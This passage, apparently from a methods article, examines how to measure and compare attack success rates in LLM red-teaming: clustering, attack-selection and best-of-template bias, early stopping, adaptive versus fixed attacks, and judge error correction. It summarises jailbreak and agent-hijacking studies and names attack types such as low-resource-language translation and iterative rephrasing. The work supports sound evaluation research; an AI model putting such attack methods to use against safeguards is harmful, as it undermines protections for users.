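Here *p<sub>gs</sub>* is the probability that a wording of goal *g* succeeds against system *s*, and *μ<sub>s</sub>* is the system's overall level. *u<sub>g</sub>* describes how easily the goal succeeds against both systems, and *v<sub>gs</sub>* describes how much more easily it succeeds against system *s*. The model treats the *u* and *v* terms as random draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero and estimates each distribution's variance.

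The estimates of *u<sub>g</sub>* are useful in themselves. NIST notes that difficulty estimates can help identify problematic questions. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. In a red-team test, a prompt that succeeds against every system is worth checking, because it may not be harmful. The variances help a team decide whether to write new goals or repeat old ones. NIST also found that a well-specified model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages.

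The narrower intervals from mixed models depend on the models' assumptions. A normal distribution, for example, poorly describes a test in which most goals never succeed and a few always do. NIST points out that, unlike simple averages, mixed models offer some ways to check such assumptions.

Converting *μ<sub>s</sub>* from log-odds to a probability gives the success rate for a typical goal, which can differ from the average rate across goals. Suppose attacks on a typical goal succeed 5% of the time and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 across goals. The average success rate is then about 13%, because the easiest goals raise the average a lot, while the hardest can't lower it much since their rates can't fall below zero. An analyst who wants the average rate has to average the probabilities over goals.

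The choice of terms matters most when comparing systems. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a random intercept for each prompt, like *u<sub>g</sub>*, to account for repeated runs of the same prompt under different conditions. With that term alone, a statistical model of systems A and B would assume that an easy goal is easier against both to the same degree. It would have no term to account for the three goals that succeeded only against A, and its interval for the difference would be too narrow. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, includes terms for how well each model does on each benchmark. These interactions can change a ranking even when the models' average effects stay the same.

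### Too few clusters

All these methods use the clusters in the test to estimate how much clusters differ from one another. With 40 goals, the estimated standard error will usually be within about 22% of the true one if the goal averages are roughly normally distributed. With seven clusters, it can be anywhere from 45% to 155% of the true value. The clustered formula also tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few clusters. With a single cluster it gives exactly zero, because the deviations from the average add up to zero.

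Replacing 1.96 with a value from the *t* distribution allows for some of this uncertainty. For 40 goals the value is 2.02, which barely changes the interval for A and B, and for seven clusters it is 2.45. Other corrections exist, but Qiu notes that they still rely on the clusters in the sample. Qiu also tested a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters:

| Test | Clusters | How often the 95% interval covered the true score |
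|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 100 problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 93% |
| | 10 templates | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks | 8 repositories | 91% |
| | 4 repositories | 82% |
| | 2 repositories | 53% |
| | 1 repository | 0% |

A mixed-effects model has the same difficulty, since it would have to estimate the variance in skill among testers from only seven people. A Bayesian version can add prior information about that variance, but with so few testers the answer may depend heavily on the prior. Qiu had more success using estimates of ρ from other data to calculate a design effect and widen ordinary intervals accordingly. These intervals covered the true score 93% to 98% of the time when problems came from few sources and the score was the success rate of a single attempt.

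In human red teaming, the number of testers is often the main limit on the effective sample size. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts produced 2,894 attacks. If the correlation ρ between one tester's attacks were 0.05, the design effect would be about 22, and the 2,894 attacks would be equivalent to about 134 independent ones. The effective sample size could never exceed 7/0.05, or 140, however many attacks these seven people made. If 30 testers had produced the same total number of attacks, the effective sample size would be about 500.

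## What if the attacks were searched for, not sampled?

A clustered standard error still assumes that the goals, templates or testers are a random sample from a larger population. Red teams seldom sample at random. They invent attacks, refine them using the system's answers, and keep the ones that work, so the final set is not a random sample from any list of attacks.

A standard error measures only how much an estimate varies around its average, and selecting attacks shifts that average. If a team's way of choosing attacks makes one system's ASR 8 points too high on average, the confidence interval will also be centred about 8 points too high. Collecting more results the same way may only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

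### Attacks kept because they worked on one system

Suppose systems A and B are equally vulnerable to a large pool of candidate attacks. For each system, 20% of the attacks can work, and those succeed half the time, so the overall success probability is 10% for both. Half of the attacks that can work on A can also work on B. A team tries the pool on A, keeps every attack that succeeds, and runs the kept attacks again on both systems. All of them can work on A, so about 50% succeed against it, but only half can work on B, so about 25% succeed against B. With 200 kept attacks, this difference would be highly significant in a paired test.

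In general, if *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are an attack's success probabilities, the expected rates on the kept attacks are

$$\text{A: } \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_A^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p_A]} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_A\,p_B]}{\mathbb{E}[p_A]}$$

Because the average of (*p<sub>A</sub>* − *p<sub>B</sub>*)² can't be negative, A's rate is at least as high as B's when the two systems have the same spread of success probabilities. The system on which the team developed its attacks therefore looks more vulnerable than a system that receives them second-hand.

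The agent-hijacking contest shows how much a model's ASR can depend on which model the attacks were first found against. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario and reran them on every model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a test built from those attacks alone would have given Opus a perfect score. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The selection of attacks also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest ASR in the contest, at 8.5%, but its ASR on the rerun attacks was 45%, below Qwen's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%. Many attacks failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten, as we would expect if some had succeeded by chance the first time.

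Rerunning the attacks removes that luck but doesn't change which attacks were chosen. A team can take an equal number of attacks from each system, which at least treats the two alike, or develop new attacks for each target.

### The best of twenty templates

A team can also mislead itself with a single system. Say it has twenty attack templates, each with a true success probability of 10%, and tries every template on the same 50 prompts. It reports the ASR of the best template. Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that one template succeeds on at most *k* prompts. If the outcomes are independent, all twenty templates stay at or below *k* with probability *F*(*k*)<sup>20</sup>, and the expected number of successes for the best one is

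$$\sum_{k=0}^{49}\left[1-F(k)^{20}\right] \approx 9.27$$

That is 18.5% of 50 prompts, for a template whose true rate is 10%. An equally vulnerable system that the team tested with one template would have an expected ASR of 10%. The exaggeration grows with the number of templates:

| Templates tried | Expected ASR of the best | How often its 95% Wilson interval lies wholly above 10% |
|---|---|---|
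| 1 | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 15.1% | 12% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 21.9% | 92% |

The interval fails because its formula applies to a single template that the team picked in advance. More prompts reduce the exaggeration, to between 2 and 3 points with 500 prompts, but they reduce the standard error at the same rate. So even in a large test, if the team compared the best of twenty templates on one system with a single template on an equally vulnerable system, an unpaired comparison would find the first system significantly worse about 21% of the time, instead of the proper 2.5%.

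Assuming independence makes this close to a worst case. If some prompts are easy for every template, the templates' success rates rise and fall together, so the highest rate stands out less. Real templates also differ in strength, so part of the best template's high rate usually reflects real strength rather than chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the genuine part from the exaggeration by writing two estimands. Let **T** be the set of templates and τ(*P*) the prompt that template τ makes from request *P*. The transfer rate is the success probability of the best template on new requests:

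$$\max_{\tau\in\mathbf{T}}\;\mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(L(\tau(P));P)=1\,]$$

The in-sample rate is what the best template scores, on average, on the *n* requests that the team used to find it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mathcal{D}^n}\left[\max_{\tau\in\mathbf{T}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(L(\tau(P_i));P_i)\right]$$

In the example they are 10% and 18.5%. For a fixed set of templates, the in-sample rate can never be the lower of the two, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. (Researchers also call an attack a "transfer attack" when they developed it on another system, which is a separate matter.)

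Both formulas describe a universal attack, in which the attacker must use the same template for every goal. A goal-specific rate counts a goal as met if any template works for it, so the attacker can use a different template for each goal. With the same twenty templates, that rate would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one research group uses the name "Top-1" for the goal-specific rate and another uses it for the best universal template. Two groups could therefore test the same system with the same templates and publish "Top-1" rates of 88% and 18%.

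Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study the same problem, which they call the winner's curse, for people who tune prompts to get correct answers. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models and measured them on university-level questions. On mathematics, with a random search, the winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 3.1 points above their reference value, a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts. Adding a conventional interval did not change the score. The winner's curse explains only part of the excess, because the best prompt should beat an average of the shortlist. Scores on held-out questions were still 1.5 points above the reference value, so choosing and scoring the prompt on the same questions probably accounts for about half the excess.

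The remedy is to choose the attack using one set of prompts and measure its ASR on another. In the example, the expected ASR on 50 new prompts is 10%. The team has to split the prompts by goal, since a test set that contains rewordings of the development goals isn't new. It also can't improve the attack after seeing the test result and then test again on the same prompts, because that turns them into development prompts.

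Trying the same number of templates on each system avoids favoring one of two equally vulnerable systems, but it can still exaggerate a real difference. Suppose system C's true rate is 10% for every template and system D's is 2%. With twenty templates on 50 prompts, the best template's expected observed rate is 18.5% for C and 6.4% for D, so an 8-point gap looks like 12 points. Getting the size of the gap right requires testing on held-out prompts.

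### Stopping when a success appears

Testers who want to show that a system can fail have no reason to continue once it has. If they then report one success in *N* tries as a rate, the average of that rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right]=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the true success probability of each try. For a true rate of 10%, this is 25.6%. A system that the team attacked until it broke would look two and a half times as vulnerable as an equal system that received a fixed 50 attacks. Dividing all successes by all tries over many goals removes most of this bias if the goals are equally hard. If they aren't, the hard goals use up most of the tries and pull the combined rate down.

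A subtler version occurs when a team comparing two equal systems checks the *p*-value after each fifth of the prompts and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten checks it is 19%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read price charts, notes that evaluators routinely stop early because of budget limits, interim results or a provider withdrawing a model. Stopping because the results look convincing raises the false-alarm rate, but running out of money does not if it has nothing to do with the results.

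The simple remedy is to fix the number of attacks in advance and report the result whatever it is. A team that wants to check results as they come in can use a sequential method. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, describes one based on e-values. An e-value is the money held by a bettor who starts with one unit and bets against the hypothesis of no difference, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks.

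We can apply this to the earlier test of A and B, in which 26 prompts succeeded only against A and 10 only against B. If the two systems have equal rates, each of these prompts is a fair coin toss. A bettor who starts with $1 and always stakes 30% of the balance on A ends with

$$1.3^{26}\times 0.7^{10}\approx \$26$$

A second bettor backs B, because the team would also have reported a difference in that direction. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, the team reports a difference only if one of the bettors reaches $40. Unless the first bettor reached $40 along the way, the sequential test finds no difference, although the exact fixed-sample test gave a *p*-value of 0.011. Even a bettor who staked the ideal 44%, which nobody could have known beforehand, would have ended just short of $40. The sequential test needs stronger evidence because it lets the team stop at any time, so a team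 that can commit to a sample size should use a fixed-sample test instead.

A confidence sequence is a range that is valid at every sample size at once. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's responses until this range lies wholly above or wholly below a tolerated failure rate. A Bayesian analysis is not automatically a substitute, because Bayes factors are unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*.

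All of these methods still need independent units. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* bets on whole episodes because the results within an episode are related, and a red team would similarly have to bet on goals rather than rewordings. These methods also don't help if the attacks came from a search on one of the systems.

### Testers who choose where to look

Human testers make more attempts where they expect to succeed. Suppose two equally vulnerable systems are tested on the same two scenarios, one where attacks succeed 20% of the time and one where they succeed 2% of the time. If the testers on one system split their attempts evenly, they get an ASR of 11%. If the testers on the other system find the easier scenario early and make 80% of their attempts there, they get 16.4%.

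Dziemian and colleagues guarded against this in the contest by giving the models random false names, different for each participant, and making the default choice of model effectively random. This kept participants from targeting a model because of its reputation, but they could still switch models and scenarios whenever they liked. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. For several models, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a strategy that had worked.

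The participants also saw each response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only about a quarter of their attempts, so a successful attack counted as a failure if the participant didn't notice it had worked. The mix of scenarios also differed between models, because three models couldn't process images and weren't tested on the computer-use scenarios. Gemini's ASR was 16.2% in those scenarios and 8.9% in the ones where agents call software tools. Gemini would still have ranked worst without the computer-use scenarios, but by a smaller margin.

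A team can limit these effects by assigning testers to systems and scenarios, or by calculating a rate for each scenario and giving the scenarios equal weight. But testers who have to follow an assigned plan may miss the unexpected failures that make human red teaming valuable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, suggests letting testers explore freely to generate attacks, then using those attacks to measure systems under a written test specification that sets the number of attacks required in each category.

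### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Many security researchers would object to making attack sets representative, because attackers don't choose attacks at random. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest attacker, who knows how it works, adapts to it and has ample computing power. An attacker who can use any attack, including those in a fixed set, will do at least as well as that set, so the set's success probability is only a lower bound on the attacker's.

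The bound can be very loose. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them, although most had originally been reported to have ASRs near zero. A public benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that relied on the wording of prompts, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

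CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a similar jump with a cleaner design. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. Red teamers then developed new attacks against it on a random subset of tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Choosing the strongest attack exaggerates both figures a little, but it can't explain the 70-point gap.

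Two papers from 2026 also found higher ASRs with adaptive attacks than with fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the ASR of the most successful attack against each defence, averaged over several defences on one small model. This average was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The evidence is weaker because it uses only the most successful attacks, and because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on just 40 cases, which they had selected as vulnerable. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed attacks that disguise the wording of a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts, which leaves almost no room for a difference between systems to show. An adaptive search succeeded 5.02% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% against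 its successor, Fable 5.1.

Lower bounds alone also can't rank two systems, since knowing that A's rate against an adaptive attacker is at least 10% and B's is at least 5% doesn't tell us which is higher. Adaptive attacks don't settle the ranking by themselves either, because a high rate may reflect a weak system or an attacker who did unusually well. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own numbers aren't necessarily comparable across defences, since they followed each defence's original test procedure. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

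Fixed sets are worth keeping because everyone can run the same attacks on every system, repeat the test next year and trace a change to particular prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes a bank of attacks whose difficulty researchers have estimated on many models, so that they can score a new model without starting again. This only works if the difficulty stays the same for the new model, and developers can train on any attack they have seen. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a development team that adds a benchmark to its training data between two versions of a system. Researchers can then no longer use that benchmark to compare the versions, even though its prompts are the same. Keeping part of the bank secret delays this problem.

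A team can also make an adaptive comparison repeatable by fixing the search and letting the attacks vary. For prompt tuning, Zhang and colleagues define the quantity to measure as the expected performance, on new questions, of whatever a search with budget *B* returns. For red teaming, it would be the probability that the attack found by a stated search against each system, within a stated budget, succeeds on new goals. The team would rerun the search for each system, so neither would be tested with attacks optimised for a different system.

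People can still disagree about what counts as an equal budget. The same number of queries may cost far more on one system than on another, and some search methods need access to a model's internal parameters, which only open-weight models allow. If the team runs only one search per system, testing on held-out goals shows precisely how good the resulting attack is, but another run of the same search might have found a much better or worse one. To estimate that variation, the team has to repeat the search several times on each system and treat each search as a cluster.

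## Can a statistically significant difference come from the judge?

The paired test of systems A and B assumed that the judge made no mistakes, and it found a significant gap of 8 percentage points. Suppose instead that attacks really succeed 22% of the time against both systems, and that the judge makes no errors on B's responses but counts one in ten of A's refusals as a successful attack. The measured ASR would then be 22% for B and about 30% for A, and the judge's errors would account for the whole gap. None of the tests described so far could detect this, because they all treat the judge's verdicts as correct.

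### How judge errors enter the ASR

A judge can miss a real success or report one that didn't happen. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If attacks on a system really succeed with probability α, the judge correctly reports a success on a share TPR × α of the responses. It wrongly reports one on a share FPR × (1 − α). The expected ASR is the sum:

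$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to construct two systems, here called G and H, that are equally vulnerable but appear not to be. Both have an attack success probability of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. Only one pair of error rates per system fits these figures:

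| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System G** | 0.76 | 0.16 | (0.76 + 0.84)/2 = 0.80 | (0.76 + 0.16)/2 = 0.46 |
| **System H** | 0.90 | 0.30 | (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80 | (0.90 + 0.30)/2 = 0.60 |

The judge is stricter with G than with H. You can't see this from its accuracy, because it makes the same number of mistakes on both systems but in different directions.

As with a biased selection of attacks, a larger test only makes the false gap of 14 points look more certain:

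| Prompts per system | Expected *z* | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 81% |
| 500 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | almost 100% |

With 1,000 prompts per system, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would typically run from about 10 to 18 points, even though the true gap is zero. Giving both systems the same prompts doesn't help, because the judge's errors depend on the responses, which still differ.

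For two equally vulnerable systems, the expected false gap is

$$(\mathrm{TPR}_H-\mathrm{TPR}_G)\,\alpha+(\mathrm{FPR}_H-\mathrm{FPR}_G)(1-\alpha)$$

so false positives matter most when successes are rare. If α is 2%, a 10-point difference in the true positive rate moves the gap by only 0.2 points. A one-point difference in the false positive rate moves it by almost a full point, which is half of the true success rate.

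If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the expected measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8 points on average. Stanford AIMS Lab makes equal error rates a condition of a valid comparison. Equal error rates keep the systems in the right order if the judge is better than chance, but the measured gap is still too small, which makes it harder to detect.

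There are several reasons to expect a judge's error rate to differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both judges, a rule and a GPT-4 model, often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe way of responding for harmful behaviour. This rarely happened with other models. Error rates may also vary with response length, and some language models favour their own writing when they act as judges.

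### A gap made of apostrophes

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) describe a false gap between two models in their own results. They sent the same 250 attack prompts once each to seven open-weight models and scored the responses with two judges. One judge was a simple rule that counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. Under this rule, the ASR was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. An unpaired test on these totals gives *z* ≈ 5.9, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a billion.

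The other judge was a language model that checked each response for harmful content. It gave the two models ASRs of 17.2% and 18.4%, a difference that is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.73).

Much of the discrepancy came from apostrophes. The phrases on the list had only straight ones, so the rule could miss a refusal such as "I can't" if it was written with a curly one. At least 80 of the 472 successes that the rule counted were refusals with curly apostrophes, 49 from Llama-3.1-8B and 31 from Llama-3.2-3B. Without its 49, Llama-3.1-8B has 53 successes instead of 102. Its ASR falls to 21.2%, and the remaining gap of 4.4 points is not significant (*z* ≈ 1.3).

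The false positive rate in the formula was very different for the two models. If the content judge is right that 204 of Llama-3.1-8B's 250 responses were failures, the apostrophes alone gave the rule a false positive rate of 24% on that model. They apparently added no false positives on Llama-3-8B. Nearly half of Llama-3.1-8B's supposed successes were refusals, so anyone who read ten of those successes at random would almost certainly have noticed the fault.

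Niloy and Rahaman warn that they haven't yet validated the content judge against human labels. They gave it only the first 500 characters of each response, and it was lenient about what counted as harmful. Most of the responses it counted gave only partial help, and Niloy and Rahaman decided to include these after seeing the results. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than the judge had. The judge was also a Phi-4 model, and Phi-4 was one of the seven systems tested.

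If only fully harmful responses count, the ASRs are 1.6% for Llama-3-8B and 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. This reverses the order, but the difference is only four responses versus one. The apostrophe count doesn't depend on the content judge, so most of the 24-point gap was certainly false. The two models could still differ by a few points in either direction, because even if every verdict of the content judge were correct, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −5 to 8 points.

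### Two judges that rank the same systems in opposite orders

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attack on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with the 520 AdvBench requests and gave the same 1,040 responses to each of eight judges. The first author also labelled every response by hand and found 22 successes against Llama-2 and 26 against Llama-3, or 4.2% and 5.0% (*p* = 0.66).

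With six of the eight judges, the two models' attack success rates were also within a percentage point of each other. Of the other two, HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the moderation tool's difference was significant (*p* = 0.03). Researchers could therefore conclude that either model is the more robust one, depending on which of these two judges they used.

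Wan and colleagues report enough counts for us to work out both judges' error rates on each model, taking the human labels as correct:

| Judge | System | True positive rate | False positive rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Llama-2 | 17 of 22 (77%) | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 4.4% |
| | Llama-3 | 10 of 26 (38%) | 0 of 494 (0%) | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | Llama-2 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 11 of 498 (2.2%) | 3.5% |
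| | Llama-3 | 6 of 26 (23%) | 34 of 494 (6.9%) | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. It still agreed with the human labels on 97% of Llama-3's responses and 98% of Llama-2's, because successes were rare. A judge that never reported a success would agree with the labels on about 95% of the responses.

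The moderation tool made errors for a different reason. It receives the response without the request, and it flags refusals that mention bombs. Of the 34 false positives on Llama-3, 32 appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Much of Llama-3's higher ASR therefore came from safe refusals that the tool counted as successful attacks.

Judges may also disagree because they define success differently. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged the story as violent, and two others treated it as a parody. Among the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. The same scores can also produce different ASRs, depending on the cutoff for success. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5, and the ASR was 4.6% when a score of 3 counted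 as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 did.

### How much can a change of judge matter?

The largest published discrepancies come from judges that only check for refusals. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests each. One attack translates a request into a language for which the model has seen little training data. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack an ASR of 96.0% (144 of 150 cases). A Qwen3 model that also rated how specific and convincing the responses were gave it 2.7% (4 of 150), which moved the attack from first place among the eight to last. The researchers examined 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

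That comparison is between attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that changing the judge reversed the overall order of the models. Vicuna-7B had the highest average ASR under all three of their judges. For a single attack, though, the choice of judge could determine whether two models seemed to differ. With an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request, keyword matching gave ASRs of 98% for Vicuna-7B and 100% for Qwen3-8B, while the Qwen3 judge gave 64% and 4%. The size of this gap is also uncertain, because nobody has validated the Qwen3 judge in this setting and it comes from the same family as Qwen3-8B.

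Judge errors accumulate when an attack goal counts as met if any of several tries succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, over 50 independent tries, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would mark 39.5% of goals as met even if every try had failed, and a judge with a rate of 3% would mark 78%. A difference of 2 percentage points in the false positive rate would thus become a difference of 39 points in the ASR between two systems that resisted every try. In the same experiment, the researchers saw a similar effect in real responses when they sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times without any attack. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, which gave an ASR of 100%, but some of the responses were incoherent. The ASR was 50% with the Qwen3 judge and about 42% in an informal reading by the researchers.

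Automated scanners, which companies use to check their systems for vulnerabilities, often depend on such rules. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source scinner in which 82% of the built-in judges are rule-based. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had a language model, Grok-4.1, judge the same responses as the built-in judges. Grok-4.1 disagreed with the built-in judges on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the responses in six.

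To find out whether Grok or the built-in judges were more accurate, the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. In the 22 unstable categories, it agreed with Grok on 89% of responses and with the built-in judges on 72%. The built-in judges did better in four categories, so replacing rules with a language model isn't always an improvement. In one category, the built-in judges agreed with the verifier only 2% of the time. Tossing a coin would produce agreement about half the time, so the two probably used opposite definitions of success there.

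These figures measure agreement with another model, which can itself be wrong. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. In most of the disagreements, the verifier had labelled the attack a success and the author had labelled it a failure.

Erez and colleagues conclude that ASRs can vary by up to 33 points either way depending on the judge. This is a worst case, because they calculate the range from the share of responses on which Grok and the verifier disagree, and the ASR would reach either end only if all the disagreements went in one direction. They also find that the ranges are about equally wide for all three models. This doesn't show that comparisons between the models are reliable, because the width reflects only how often the judge was wrong, and the judge of systems G and H was wrong equally often on both.

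*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that a judge's accuracy varies with the system and the attack. It compares four common judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four models to several attacks. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges usually recognise. The result therefore applies only to responses that look harmful, which are the ones that determine an ASR. Among these, the judges are bad at telling real successes from false ones.

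### Correcting the ASR

If we know a judge's error rates on a system, we can undo their effect. Solving the formula for α gives

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For systems G and H, it removes the false gap:

$$\text{G: } \frac{0.46-0.16}{0.76-0.16}=0.50 \qquad\qquad \text{H: } \frac{0.60-0.30}{0.90-0.30}=0.50$$

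The team needs separate error rates for each system. If it labelled responses from both systems together and used the average rates, 0.83 and 0.23, the corrected estimates would be 0.38 for G and 0.62 for H, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Error rates that a judge's developer measured on other models could distort the estimates in a similar way.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the share of reported successes that are real. This removes the false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. The result is TPR × α, which is below the true success probability α unless the judge detects every real success.

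The full correction costs precision. Dividing by (TPR − FPR), here 0.6, also divides the standard error by 0.6. With 1,000 prompts per system, the 95% margin for the gap between G and H grows from ±4.3 to ±7.2 points, even if the team knows the error rates exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from human labels, which adds two more sources of error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR})+\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{TPR})+(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{FPR})}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

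Suppose people label another 200 responses from each system, about half of them real successes. The corrected margin grows to ±14.7 points. If the team compared the two systems using only these human labels, the margin would be ±9.8 points. The correction gives a wider margin because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though they also directly show how often attacks succeeded.

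Evaluating well-defended systems takes even more labels. Suppose the true attack success rate is 2% and the judge has a false positive rate of 3%. With 200 labelled responses, the standard error of the false positive rate is about 1.2 points, more than half of the 2% the team wants to measure. Reducing it to half a point takes about 1,200 labels per system. If the judge is little better than chance, TPR − FPR is close to zero and no realistic number of labels will make the estimate precise enough to use.

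### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the labels. The judge scores a large number of responses, *N*, and both the judge and people score a smaller random sample of *n* responses from the same system. The estimate is the judge's ASR plus the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts:

$$\hat\alpha_{\mathrm{PPI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-J_j)$$

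Here *J* is the judge's verdict and *s* is the human label, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On average, the judge's ASR for G is 4 points too low and its ASR for H is 10 points too high. The estimates are therefore 0.46 + 0.04 and 0.60 − 0.10, or 0.50 for both. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha_{\mathrm{PPI}})=\frac{\sigma_J^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{s-J}^2}{n}$$

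where σ² is the variance of the judge's verdicts in the first term and of the differences in the second. The better the judge, the smaller the second term, and the fewer labels the team needs.

A mediocre judge barely reduces the margin of error. With 1,000 judged responses and 200 human-labelled ones per system, the margin for the gap between G and H is ±9.7 points, practically the same as with the human labels alone. If the judge were right 95% of the time about both successes and failures, the margin would be ±6.2 points.

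The labelled responses must be a random sample of each system's responses in the test. If people label only the responses that the judge flagged, the correction won't account for successful attacks that the judge missed. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests having people label the responses the judge is least certain about. This can reduce the number of labels needed, but the team then has to reweight the labelled responses to represent all the responses. The team should also hide which system wrote each response, since people, like the judge, can be stricter with one system.

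Both methods replace the judge's definition of success with the labellers', so the labellers need a written definition. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people assessed whether a model had tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. Wan and colleagues treated weapons and hacking similarly, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. An obvious joke headline could therefore be a success under the first definition but not the second, and more labelling wouldn't show which definition is right for the buyer.

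## Does a higher success probability make a system more vulnerable?

Suppose a team knows the exact attack success probabilities of two systems, with no error from chance, the choice of attacks or the judge. Whether the system with the higher probability is more vulnerable still depends on how the probability is defined: how many attempts the attacker gets, which attacks count and how much weight each gets, and how harmful a response must be to count as a success. Changing any of these can change which system has the higher probability.

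### One try compared with hundreds

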